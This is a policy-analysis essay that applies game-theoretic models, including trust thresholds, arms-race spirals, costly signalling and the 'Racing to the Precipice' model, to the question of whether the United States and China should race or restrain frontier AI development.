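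## When high stakes justify planning for the worst case

Better estimates cannot remove all doubt about a rival. An American official may correctly put the chance of a secret Chinese lead at 5% and still have to decide what to do about it. If falling behind meant permanent subordination, even a chance that small might be a good reason to race.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, made a similar argument in June 2024 in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness*. He compared the advantage from superintelligence to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. Aschenbrenner thought automated scientists could fit decades of military progress into a few years, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. If AI began to improve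 itself rapidly, a lead of months might be enough. He expected the leader to be able to destroy even a nuclear deterrent by tracking submarines, sabotaging missiles with tiny drones and shooting down the rest. He admitted that he did not know what the Chinese government intended, but wanted the United States to assume an all-out Chinese effort.

American leaders used a simpler version of the argument in September 2026. Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because he saw leadership in AI as a contest with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. His claim depends on an unstated estimate of what China would do, because the United States would keep its lead if both countries stopped.

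### The trust threshold

Four payoffs determine how much a government must trust its rival before it holds back. Call them R if both hold back, T if the government races alone, P if both race and S if it holds back alone. If the rival will hold back with probability q, the two choices are worth:

holding back = qR + (1 − q)S

racing = qT + (1 − q)P

Holding back is at least as good when q(R − T) ≥ (1 − q)(P − S). Solving for q gives the trust threshold:

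q ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

Here P − S is the loss from holding back when the rival races, and R − T is the loss from racing when the rival holds back. Both are positive in an assurance game. If T is larger than R, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and racing is the better choice however much each side trusts the other.

| What the government expects | R | T | P | S | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
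| Falling behind is a setback | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Falling behind means subordination | 10 | 8 | 4 | −20 | 0.92 |
| Subordination, and racing risks loss of control | 10 | 2 | −16 | −20 | 0.33 |

In the second row, a government that is 90% sure its rival will hold back should still race, because racing is worth 7.6 on average and holding back is worth 7. Few governments could honestly claim to be more certain than that, given how overconfident the officials in Friedman's survey were. If S were −1,000, a one in 500 chance that the rival was racing would justify racing. This is the best argument for worst-case planning, and it applies even when a government judges its rival correctly.

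The third row adds the danger that a hurried developer loses control of its AI, which would harm both countries. Racing alone becomes worth 6 less and racing together 20 less, because the example assumes that two hurried programmes are much more dangerous than one. Now the government should hold back even if it thinks the rival will probably race. The example leaves S at −20 because subordination is already so bad that an accident by the rival might not make it much worse. If the danger from a rival racing alone also lowered S by 6, to −26, the threshold would be 0.56.

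A simple RAND model shows why higher stakes can point either way. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, the first country to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a chance x of coming first, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added risk of catastrophe. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is larger than c. If it is smaller, each country does best by matching the other, and putting their payoffs into the formula gives:

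trust threshold = (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c

If A is 100, B is 0 and x is 0.2, the numerator is 30, so the threshold is 0.75 when c is 40 and 0.30 when c is 100. Assuming the worst about the rival increases A − B and so raises the level of trust an official needs, while assuming the worst about the technology increases c and lowers it.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely a catastrophic loss of control must be for restraint to become stable. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance is enough. If it is only as bad as winning is good, the chance must be 50%. As the post points out, these figures do not depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival, but that does affect how much trust is needed for restraint. With a 20% chance of a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, the trust threshold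 is 0.44 if losing to the rival is as bad as winning is good, and 0.80 if it is as bad as the catastrophe. A commenter questioned whether leaders would value winning so little, since a leader who hoped that superintelligence would cure ageing might see the prize as decades of extra life.

### Maximin and regret

The trust threshold comes from expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability. A planner who distrusts every estimate of the rival may prefer a rule that seems to need no probabilities. Under maximin, the planner chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, the planner works out how far each option falls short of the best reply to each thing the rival might do, then chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The table applies both rules to the payoffs above.

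| Payoffs | Worst outcome of holding back | Worst outcome of racing | Largest regret from holding back | Largest regret from racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setback | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Subordination | −20 | 4 | 24 | 2 |
| Subordination and loss of control | −20 | −16 | 4 | 8 |

Both rules favour racing in the first two rows. In the third, maximin still favours racing because its worst outcome, −16, is slightly better than the −20 risked by holding back. Maximin would favour racing even if the rival were 99% certain to hold back, although holding back would then be worth 9.7 on average and racing only 1.8. Minimax regret favours holding back in the third row. With two options and two possible replies, it always gives the same answer as expected value at even odds, so a planner who uses it to avoid estimating the rival's intentions is in effect assuming a 50% chance that the rival will hold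 back.

Maximin has a further problem when racing is dangerous. The −16 in the table is an average over outcomes, some of which are far worse. A strict worst-case planner should use the worst of them, which may be human extinction. But extinction is also the worst outcome of holding back, because the rival may race and lose control of its own system. Both options then have the same worst case, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. A planner who gets a clear answer from it has probably assumed the worst about the rival but not about the race.

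Some officials may think that domination by a rival is worse than a shared catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that the attitude behind the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

The −20 for subordination assumes that the winner could dominate the loser. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that dominance follows from being first. They suggest that the advantage may depend on the size of the lead. If AI advanced through numbered levels, level 30 might defeat level 15 but not level 29. Supporters of racing tend to assume instead that one of these levels gives its owner power over everyone below it. A large lead may be hard to get, because copying an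 advance is often easier than making it. Military dominance may also take time, since an AI that designs better drones still needs factories to build them. They cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that countries are slow to turn such advances into military dominance.

According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligent attacker. Aschenbrenner would reply that a billion automated scientists will find methods nobody can yet imagine. Neither side can test its claim, because no superintelligent system exists.

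If AI can speed up its own development, with each system quickly designing a better one, a small lead could become a large one before anyone catches up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes the heavy use of AI coding agents in AI engineering as arguably an early stage of this process. Most 2026 estimates put the American lead at three to nine months. Even on *Situational Awareness*' account, a lead that short would be decisive only if the process were very fast.

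A planner should take a small chance of a decisive lead into account, but weight it by its probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that falling behind means subordination, worth −20, and a 90% chance that it is a setback, worth 0. S then averages −2, and the trust threshold is 0.75, compared with 0.92 if subordination were certain.

### Whether racing would secure it

A government that races may lose its gains to theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of computer security, on which only a company at the highest level could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Experts generally placed AI companies at level two or three in 2025, and reaching level four or five would take more than a few months. Aschenbrenner likewise expected that, unless American laboratories became much more secure, China would steal the key methods or a finished model,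 and might then overtake the United States by taking less care. Without better security, an American race would speed up AI development in both countries.

The rival may also try to stop the leader by force. In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Eric Drexler argues that a state that believed it was losing, "rightly or wrongly", might take extreme measures, such as setting off a nuclear explosion high above the sea, which could destroy data centres far inland without directly killing anyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* presents an attack as less certain, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over research that looked harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and might risk it again to prevent a decisive Chinese lead.

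A winner that loses control of its system gains no advantage. Aschenbrenner took this danger seriously and thought a lead was the best protection against it, because a country two years ahead could stop for six months to make its AI safe, whereas one two months ahead could not. He dismissed a treaty as "fanciful", because each side would be too tempted to break out of it and too afraid that the other would. Supporters of racing add that safety researchers need powerful models, both to study and to use as assistants.

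Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that powerful models help, but think racing wastes much of the benefit. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI. Many safety methods are tests for danger, which are of little use to a company under too much competitive pressure to stop when a model fails. Aschenbrenner's plan has also become harder to carry out since 2024. A six-month stop would use up most or all of a lead of three to nine months, unless China stopped as well.

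### When the rival responds to the choice

The threshold formula treats the rival's choice as fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against an opponent that will race whatever happens, because they think no real opponent is like that. In their view, a country makes its rival less likely to race by holding back, and may convince the rival that it has no choice but to race by racing itself.

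This can change which choice is better. With the payoffs for subordination alone, the threshold is 0.92. But if the rival would hold back only 20% of the time when the government raced, racing would be worth 4.8 on average instead of 7.6, and holding back would be better if it made the rival at least 83% likely to hold back too.

It is uncertain how much influence the United States has over China's choice. Chinese experts told the state newspaper *Global Times* that the Americans who want to slow down and those who do not are both trying to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). If Chinese leaders see American restraint that way, they may not return it. They might even see it as a chance to get ahead, since Wohlstetter argued that a state may build more when it expects an easy lead.

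Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present their overall case in four payoff tables. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind, in which mutual restraint is worth 3, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and lone restraint 0. They then lower mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, and racing alone to 3 because a lead may not be decisive. Finally, they raise mutual restraint to 5, mainly for the benefits of cooperation, which makes the game an assurance game with a trust threshold of 0.33.

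They warn readers to trust only the order of the numbers, but the threshold depends on the differences between them. If mutual restraint were worth 3.1 instead of 5, the order would be the same and the threshold would be 0.91. Their argument therefore shows that a stable agreement is possible, but not that it would need little trust. They also concede that if countries cannot agree to cooperate, racing may look like one of the few ways left to protect themselves.

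### A model of a moratorium

The race-or-pause model by Roussel and colleagues combines several of these considerations. It sets the benefit of winning safely at 1 and measures the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, C, on the same scale. W is the winner's advantage, so the loser of a safe contest gets 1 − W. Technological uncertainty is σ, and when it is small, a slight edge in capability or speed nearly decides the contest. A state that pauses gives up speed but would build superintelligence safely if it won. The 15% risk of catastrophe applies only if a state that races wins. A pause slows the contest, but one state still wins.

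For two equally capable states, the formulas in the model's appendix give these minimum values of C:

pause if the rival pauses: C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × 0.5 − 1

pause even if the rival races: C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × 0.5 − 1

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
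| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause even without trust. In between, each wants to match the other, and the trust threshold falls quickly as C rises, from about 0.79 when C is 2 to about 0.20 when C is 5.

The model also shows that overrating a rival can make a state less willing to pause. In one case, a state's lead gives it a 73% chance of winning if both sides make the same choice. It prefers to match the rival's pause once C reaches 0.4, but if it wrongly believes that the two are level, C must reach 1.6. The trailing state, however, will join a pause only if C is at least 2.8, because racing is its best chance to overtake.

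These results depend on the strong simplifying assumptions that two states choose only once and at the same time, that a pause removes all danger, and that the contest ends when one of them builds superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues based the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, and they expect that adding more countries would leave less room for a pause. Root (2026) presents another RAND model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. It goes beyond a fixed risk by adding dangers that accumulate over time, which Root finds could create conditions for cooperation.

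Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls, warnings from scientists and the government safety institutes founded since 2023 as evidence that fear of losing control is spreading. But C in the model is the decision-maker's own estimate. Trump's rejection of a slowdown suggests that he thinks the danger is low, the prize is large or China is unlikely to show restraint.

### Hedging and waiting

A government that fears the worst has options other than racing. Better security at AI laboratories has the widest support, since Aschenbrenner wanted it as part of a race and it would also help a country that held back. If a rival cannot steal the leader's models, the leader loses less by holding back alone. In the subordination example, raising S from −20 to −5 lowers the trust threshold from 0.92 to 0.82.

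Readiness to resume has a similar effect. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and stops, while China secretly continues and closes the gap by one month every month. If American officials take three months to notice and their companies need one month to restart, the United States will still be two months ahead when it resumes. If its initial lead were only three months, it would restart a month behind. Readiness also carries a risk, because Chinese officials could see idle data centres and waiting staff as preparations to break out of the agreement.

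*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States hedge more broadly by making its AI industry more resilient, preparing to counter AI-enabled weapons and keeping its long-term options open, without trying to win the race or slow it. Drexler favours early joint work on safety standards, defensive uses of AI and ways to check agreements, because these steps would help both sides and leave most options open. As a precedent, the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety methods would make a rival's race less likely to end in disaster, but it could also make racing more attractive, because a lower c raises the trust threshold in the RAND formula.

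Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterrence instead, with each country threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about it. Deterrence could buy time, but if AI projects became too secure to hack or sabotage, missiles would be the only way left to stop them. A government that wrongly believed its rival was training a superintelligence might then fire on the data centre it suspected. That could start a war, whereas without deterrence the same overestimate might start a race.

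Waiting for better information is often worth more than worst-case planners assume. In the subordination example, a government that is 90% sure its rival is holding back gets 7.6 on average by racing at once. If it could first learn what the rival was doing, it would race only against a rival that raced, and would average 9.4 if the delay did no harm. A method that caught only 80% of secret races would still give 8.9, provided it never gave a false alarm. Delay would make a late start worth less than the usual 4, but with full information, waiting would still be better than racing at once unless a late start were worth less than −14, which is most of the way to the value of subordination.

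Waiting works only if the information arrives while a late start is still possible. Drexler thinks no government can be confident that its main uncertainties will ever be resolved, and a rival whose AI was improving itself might win within weeks of being discovered. The repeated version of Abraham and colleagues' model suggests that waiting is easier while AGI is still some way off. When AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, the steady benefits of ordinary AI progress outweigh the prize for being first, so a country has less to gain by breaking restraint. A government that delays the decision until AGI looks close will have to make it when a mistake in either direction would do the most harm.

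## How doubt about a rival's motives breaks restraint in formal models

Each government in an AI rivalry knows its own preferences but not the other's, a situation game theorists call incomplete information. Even if both would rather hold back, neither can rule out that the other would race regardless.

*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) sets out a simple model with two kinds of state. A "normal" state prefers mutual restraint, and a "bad" one always takes the hawkish action. If either side thinks the other is likely enough to be bad, both act hawkishly, so restraint requires each side to trust the other. Suppose Chinese leaders are confident of American motives but know that American officials strongly distrust theirs. They should expect the United States to race, and so they race too.

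In a model with only two kinds of state, a 1% chance that a rival is bad rarely matters unless trusting a bad rival would lead to an enormous loss. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that a doubt this small can start an arms race if states differ by degrees.

### How arming spreads

In their model, two states decide once, at the same time, whether to build new weapons. The table gives one state's payoffs.

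| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −d |
| **Arm** | m − c | −c |

Here m is the gain from being the only one armed, and d is the loss from being the only one unarmed. Each state knows only its own cost of arming, c, which may include money, moral reluctance and forgone spending on the leader's other priorities. The two costs are drawn independently from a distribution that both states know.

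A state whose cost is below m will arm even against a rival that is sure to hold back. These are the aggressive states, and all the others prefer mutual restraint. If a state thinks its rival will arm with probability p, arming is worth (1 − p)m − c on average and holding back is worth −pd. It therefore arms if:

c < (1 − p)m + pd

Suppose that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, m is 0.1, and d is 1. The 10% of states with costs below 0.1 will arm regardless. A state with a cost of 0.15 doesn't want to arm first, but it knows there is at least a 10% chance that its rival will arm, which raises the right-hand side to 0.19. So it arms, as does every other state with a cost below 0.19. The chance of meeting an armed rival is then at least 19%, so states with costs up to 0.271 arm too, and so on.

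The process stops at a state that is indifferent between arming and holding back. Because costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share of states that arm equals that state's cost, so p = (1 − p)m + pd. Solving for p gives:

p = m / (1 + m − d)

| Loss from being the only one unarmed (d) | Aggressive states | Armed after 3 rounds of reasoning | After 10 rounds | In the end | Chance that both hold back |
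|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10% | 22% | 32% | 33% | 44% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 24% | 45% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 10% | 27% | 65% | 100% | 0% |

If only the aggressive states armed, both sides would hold back 81% of the time. When d is 1, they never both hold back, even though the game is an assurance game in 81% of cases. When d is 0.8, a fifth of states have costs so high that they would rather stay unarmed even against an armed rival, and because of them arming spreads to only a third of states. Baliga and Sjöström exclude such states by assuming that d is higher than any state's cost.

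When d is 1, the share of aggressive states makes surprisingly little difference to how many states eventually arm. Even if only 1% are aggressive (m = 0.01), the formula gives 100% arming, compared with less than 5% when d is 0.8. But with 1% aggressive, it takes 69 rounds of reasoning before half of all states arm, compared with seven when 10% are aggressive. Few officials reason that far, though they could reach the same result in one step by assuming that rivals usually arm.

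Jervis thought spirals happen partly because leaders do not understand them, but the leaders in this model understand the spiral perfectly and arm because they expect their rivals to understand it too.

### What stops the spread

Arming spreads to everyone only if each group that arms frightens another group with slightly higher costs into arming too. Baliga and Sjöström express this as the multiplier condition, F(c)d ≥ c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of states whose cost is c or less. If costs are spread evenly, the condition holds whenever d is at least as high as the highest cost.

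The condition fails if low costs are rare enough. If F(c) is c², so that most states find arming expensive, and m is 0.1 and d is 1, then 1% of states are again aggressive, but in one equilibrium only 1.2% arm. In another, every state arms, because arming is still a good reply to a rival that is sure to arm. The danger therefore comes less from the aggressive states than from the many states that are almost aggressive. An official judging whether a rival will keep to a pause should ask how much it would take to frighten the rival, as well as whether the rival wants to dominate.

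The condition also fails when each side knows the other's cost fairly accurately. If one side's cost is public knowledge, arming can't spread through the whole range, even if the other's stays secret.

### What talk can do

Every state in the model wants its rival to hold back, whatever it plans to do itself, so every state has a reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if peaceful states said "dove" and more aggressive ones said "hawk", an arms race would be certain.

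They found that a stranger arrangement does work. The very tough states, which have the lowest costs, say "dove", and so do the normal states, which have the highest. The fairly tough states in between say "hawk". If both states say "hawk", both hold back. If only one says "hawk", both arm. If both say "dove", the normal states hold back and the very tough ones arm.

Fairly tough states care most about matching their rival, so they say "hawk", which gets them into more races but always lets them know what the rival will do. Very tough states say "dove" in the hope of catching a normal rival unarmed. Because the fairly tough states have identified themselves, a gap in costs separates the very tough states from the normal ones, and fear no longer spreads from one group to the other.

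This kind of talk works only if aggressive states are rare. Suppose that costs are again spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that d is 1.5, so that without talk everyone arms. If 0.1% of states are aggressive, Baliga and Sjöström's equations have a solution in which both sides hold back 88% of the time. If 1% are aggressive, both hold back 68% of the time. Above about 5.6%, the equations have no solution and talk fails. The limit is higher when d, the loss from being the only side unarmed, is smaller. In the earlier example, where d was 1 and 10% of states were aggressive, talk could still let both sides hold back 38% of the time.

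In the 1% case, a normal state that has exchanged "dove" messages still faces an 11% chance that its rival will arm. About nine in ten of those rivals would have preferred mutual restraint, but arming costs them so little that they won't risk staying unarmed.

Baliga and Sjöström illustrate the danger with the 1935 naval agreement, which limited the German fleet to 35% of the size of the British one. The British thought trusting Hitler was worth the risk, but he signed treaties he did not intend to respect. The 1963 test ban treaty may have been sincere on both sides. They add that talk does not solve the problem of a faulty warning system, or of a first-mover advantage so large that the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

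### What a state learns when its rival arms

Baliga and Sjöström's states act only once, so they can't learn from each other's actions. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd, 1997) allows for such learning. Each state in Kydd's model is either greedy or interested only in security. It gathers its own imperfect intelligence about its rival, which leaves it either trusting or fearful.

In the outcome that produces a spiral, a trusting security seeker doesn't build weapons but a fearful one does. A state that sees its rival building weapons can therefore rule out that the rival is a trusting security seeker, so it has good reason to become more suspicious even without any psychological bias.

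How much more suspicious it should become depends on how many security seekers it thinks are frightened. Suppose that 20% of states are greedy and always build, and that a share f of the security seekers build out of fear. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has appeared, the chance that a state that builds is greedy is:

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8f)

If fear leads every security seeker to build weapons, the chance that a rival that builds is greedy is 20%, and seeing its weapons adds no information. If half of security seekers build, the chance is 33%, and if only a tenth do, it is 71%. A government that considers itself obviously harmless, as Acheson's did over NATO, will assume that few peaceful states could be afraid of it, and so will treat a rival's buildup as strong evidence of greed. A more accurate count of the rival's weapons would not correct this mistake,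 because the mistake is about the rival's beliefs.

Kydd also found that a security seeker can sometimes reduce fear by not building arms. Weak states and states that an arms race or war would hurt especially badly are the most likely to do so.

In a later book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Kydd concluded that tragic spirals, in which both sides want only security, are probably "a small proportion of observed conflicts", especially as information improves. If states' beliefs are roughly accurate, states are most afraid where greedy rivals are common, and most of the resulting conflicts involve at least one greedy state.

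How small that proportion is depends on the stakes. Suppose peaceful states race only when their trust in a rival falls below the trust threshold, and their trust matches the true share of peaceful states. The chance that both sides in a race are peaceful then can't exceed the square of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.33, at most 11% of races would be tragic. With the threshold of 0.92 that applied when falling behind meant subordination, up to 85% could be. Acemoglu and Wolitzky dispute Kydd's conclusion for a different reason, arguing that even rare errors in observing the other side can make tragic conflict common in a long relationship.

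### Signals that a hostile state would not send

A state can try to prove that it is peaceful by sending a costly signal, which is an act that a hostile state would refuse to take. Kydd (2000) showed that reassurance is possible if trustworthy states will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give payoffs for Kydd's model that show why the size of the risk matters. A peaceful state gets 2 from mutual restraint and 1 from racing alone, while a hostile state gets 1 from mutual restraint and 2 from racing alone. Either kind gets −1 for holding back alone and 0 if both race. The two states play two rounds, and the first round's payoffs are multiplied by s, the first round's stakes relative to the second's. Each state assigns probability q to the other being peaceful.

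If peaceful states hold back in the first round and hostile ones race, each side knows in the second round what it is facing. A hostile state might try to spoil this by holding back at first, so that it can exploit a reassured rival later. Its average payoffs are:

racing at once = 2sq

pretending to be peaceful = q(s + 2) − (1 − q)s

Racing at once is at least as good when s is 2q or more. For a peaceful state, holding back is worth q(2s + 2) − (1 − q)s and racing is worth qs. When q is below one half, the state will hold back only if s is no more than 2q/(1 − 2q).

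| Chance that the rival is peaceful | Lowest stakes a hostile state won't risk | Highest stakes a peaceful state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Both kinds of state lose equally if the other takes advantage of them, but only the hostile one gives up something it wants by not taking advantage itself. There is therefore always some size of concession that a peaceful state will risk and a hostile one won't, so Kydd argued that peaceful states can reassure each other however little trust they start with. In practice, the range of suitable concessions may be too narrow to find. At 10% trust, the concession must be worth between 20% and 25% of what is at stake later, and no government can measure its own stakes that precisely, let alone its rival's.

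Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums. As Kydd predicted, pairs of peaceful players cooperated most often after a first round with middling stakes. At the lowest stakes, hostile players sent over 40% of the cooperative signals, so a signal was weak evidence of peaceful motives. At the highest stakes, hostile players sent only about 15% of the signals, but few peaceful players risked cooperating.

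But reassurance worked much less well than the model predicts. Even with high initial trust and the best choice of stakes, only 54% of peaceful pairs cooperated in the second round. Peaceful players refused to cooperate at the start in 43% of the cases where cooperating would have earned them more on average. Those who refused judged their partners correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a trait of some people rather than a rational response to danger. Experienced officials might do better than students, but they also have more to lose than the dollar at stake in the experiment.

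Officials can also overlook signals that required a rival to make real sacrifices. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) draws on more than 30,000 documents about how Britain viewed Nazi Germany and how the Carter and Reagan administrations viewed the Soviet Union. Leaders sometimes ignored such signals and relied on vivid impressions from personal meetings, while intelligence agencies focused on the weapons they were used to counting. Yarhi-Milo argues that hawks are less likely to accept a reassuring act as sincere, because they can attribute it to deception, economic need or domestic politics.

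### When mistrust is justified

Some rivals do want to dominate, and states are right to distrust them. Kydd argued that most of the mistrust in the Cold War was justified because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy. Historians have long disputed this judgement, and it covers only one rivalry, but it comes from a scholar whose own models show how peaceful states can frighten each other by accident.

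The right policy depends on which kind of rival a government faces. *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) describes the usual prescription, which is to deter a greedy state but pay attention to the security dilemma when dealing with an insecure one. *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (Glaser, 1992) had already warned that this division leaves out states that are both greedy and insecure. Threats may frighten such a state into building more, and concessions may give it a chance to take advantage. If China is such a state, its ambition and its fear of American containment are both real, and evidence of one would not rule out the other. The same applies when Chinese officials judge the United States.

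Doubt can make an agreement easier. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that political upheaval in a rival country can create an opportunity for one. A government that is 90% sure its rival would cheat won't sign anything, but if a change of leadership reduces that to 50%, an agreement with close monitoring may be worth the risk. On this account, uncertainty about Gorbachev and Reagan helped produce the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Doubt therefore threatens restraint most between states that used to trust each other, and may help states that were sure their rival would cheat.

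### Which assumptions fit AI

The central assumption of these models, that neither side knows how reluctant the other is to race, fits AI well. Much of that reluctance comes from fear of losing control of the technology, and nobody outside a government can measure how seriously its leaders take that danger. Public statements are a poor guide, partly because rivals are also bargaining. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that states exaggerate how far their goals conflict when they want leverage and understate it when they want to reassure. Washington and Beijing are trying to gain leverage and reassure each other at the same time, over chips as well as safety.

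Other assumptions make the models too pessimistic. Baliga and Sjöström treat the cost of arming as the same whatever the rival does, but two hurried AI programmes may be more dangerous than one. In their formula, adding a cost k when both race has the same effect as lowering d by k. Setting k to 0.2 turns the example in which everyone arms into the one in which a third do. They also assume that a state that arms is never weaker than its rival. But a country behind in AI may race and still lose, so it has less reason to race out of fear.

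Baliga and Sjöström also assume that the two sides' costs of arming are independent. In AI, both costs would depend partly on the same facts, since a serious accident could alarm both governments. If an accident raised every state's cost by 0.2 in the example where m is 0.1 and d is 1, no state would want to arm first, and the share that armed would fall from 100% to zero. But this would happen only if each government knew that the other had been alarmed too. If Chinese leaders thought the Americans had dismissed the accident, they would still expect a race.

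Restraint is harder to maintain when each country has several decision-makers. Baliga and Sjöström treat each country as a single actor, but several companies in each country build frontier AI. If each of five developers independently had a 10% chance of racing regardless of what its rivals did, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would race. A government that wanted restraint would have to control that company before it could offer the rival country much reassurance.

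Costly signals may be the hardest part of these models to apply to AI. An American promise to delay the release of a model would prove little, because a government seeking dominance could make the same promise and let its companies keep training in private. Leaving a large data centre idle would be more convincing, because a government seeking dominance would want to use that computing power. It might still not persuade the Chinese experts who see even an American slowdown as containment. The signal would also have to come early, when losing a few months of work could not decide the contest. Later, a pause large enough to convince the rival might be too risky for a peaceful government.

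## When better information about a rival makes a race more dangerous

In some formal models of technology races, a disaster becomes more likely when each side knows exactly how capable the other is. Better intelligence, the obvious remedy for overestimating a rival, can therefore make the race more dangerous in these models. The uncertainty they cover is about who is ahead and by how much, not each other's motives.

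### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

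A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, the team does not care who wins. The maximum ability, µ, sets how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 3, dropping every precaution makes up only a third of the difference between the strongest possible team and the weakest.

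The table gives the chance of disaster under three conditions, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | µ | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 40% | 50% | 54% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest condition, because a team that does not know its own strength has more reason for caution than one that knows it is weak. Under private knowledge, where each team knows only its own capability, a weak team has little to lose by taking risks because it will probably be beaten anyway, but it sometimes wins because its rivals are even weaker. If everyone's capability is known, the danger comes from near ties. As µ grows, near ties become rare more slowly than races in which every team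 is weak, so full knowledge is the most dangerous condition in the first two rows. In the last row, where ability matters less and enmity is lower, full knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

Governments already know a good deal about their own country's AI, so they cannot choose complete ignorance. The useful comparison for them is between the last two columns, where openness can double the risk, leave it unchanged or reduce it.

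### Near ties and wide gaps

The highest score always wins in that model, but real research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, the chance that state 1 wins is:

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. A competitor with a lead of 0.1 in k wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 73% when m is 10 and 99% when m is 50. As m approaches infinity, the model becomes the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

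Emery-Xu and colleagues found that states cut safety further to win when they learn they are close to a rival, but compete less when they learn they are far apart.

Suppose enmity is 0.9, decisiveness is unlimited and the leader's capability is 1.33. If each state knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7, so the risk of disaster is 30% whatever the follower's capability.

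Now suppose both learn that the follower's capability is 1.24, a gap of 0.09. If the leader stayed at 0.7, the follower could win with a safety level just below 0.61. That would be worth about 0.61 to the follower, compared with 0.07 for letting the leader win. To stay ahead, the leader must cut safety until the follower no longer gains by undercutting it, which happens at:

leader's safety = gap / enmity = 0.09 / 0.9 = 0.1

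The risk is then 90%. If both had instead learned that the follower's capability was only 0.43, a gap of 0.9, the leader could have taken every precaution and the risk would have been zero. When capabilities range up to 1.44, the two effects cancel out on average, as the third row of the table shows.

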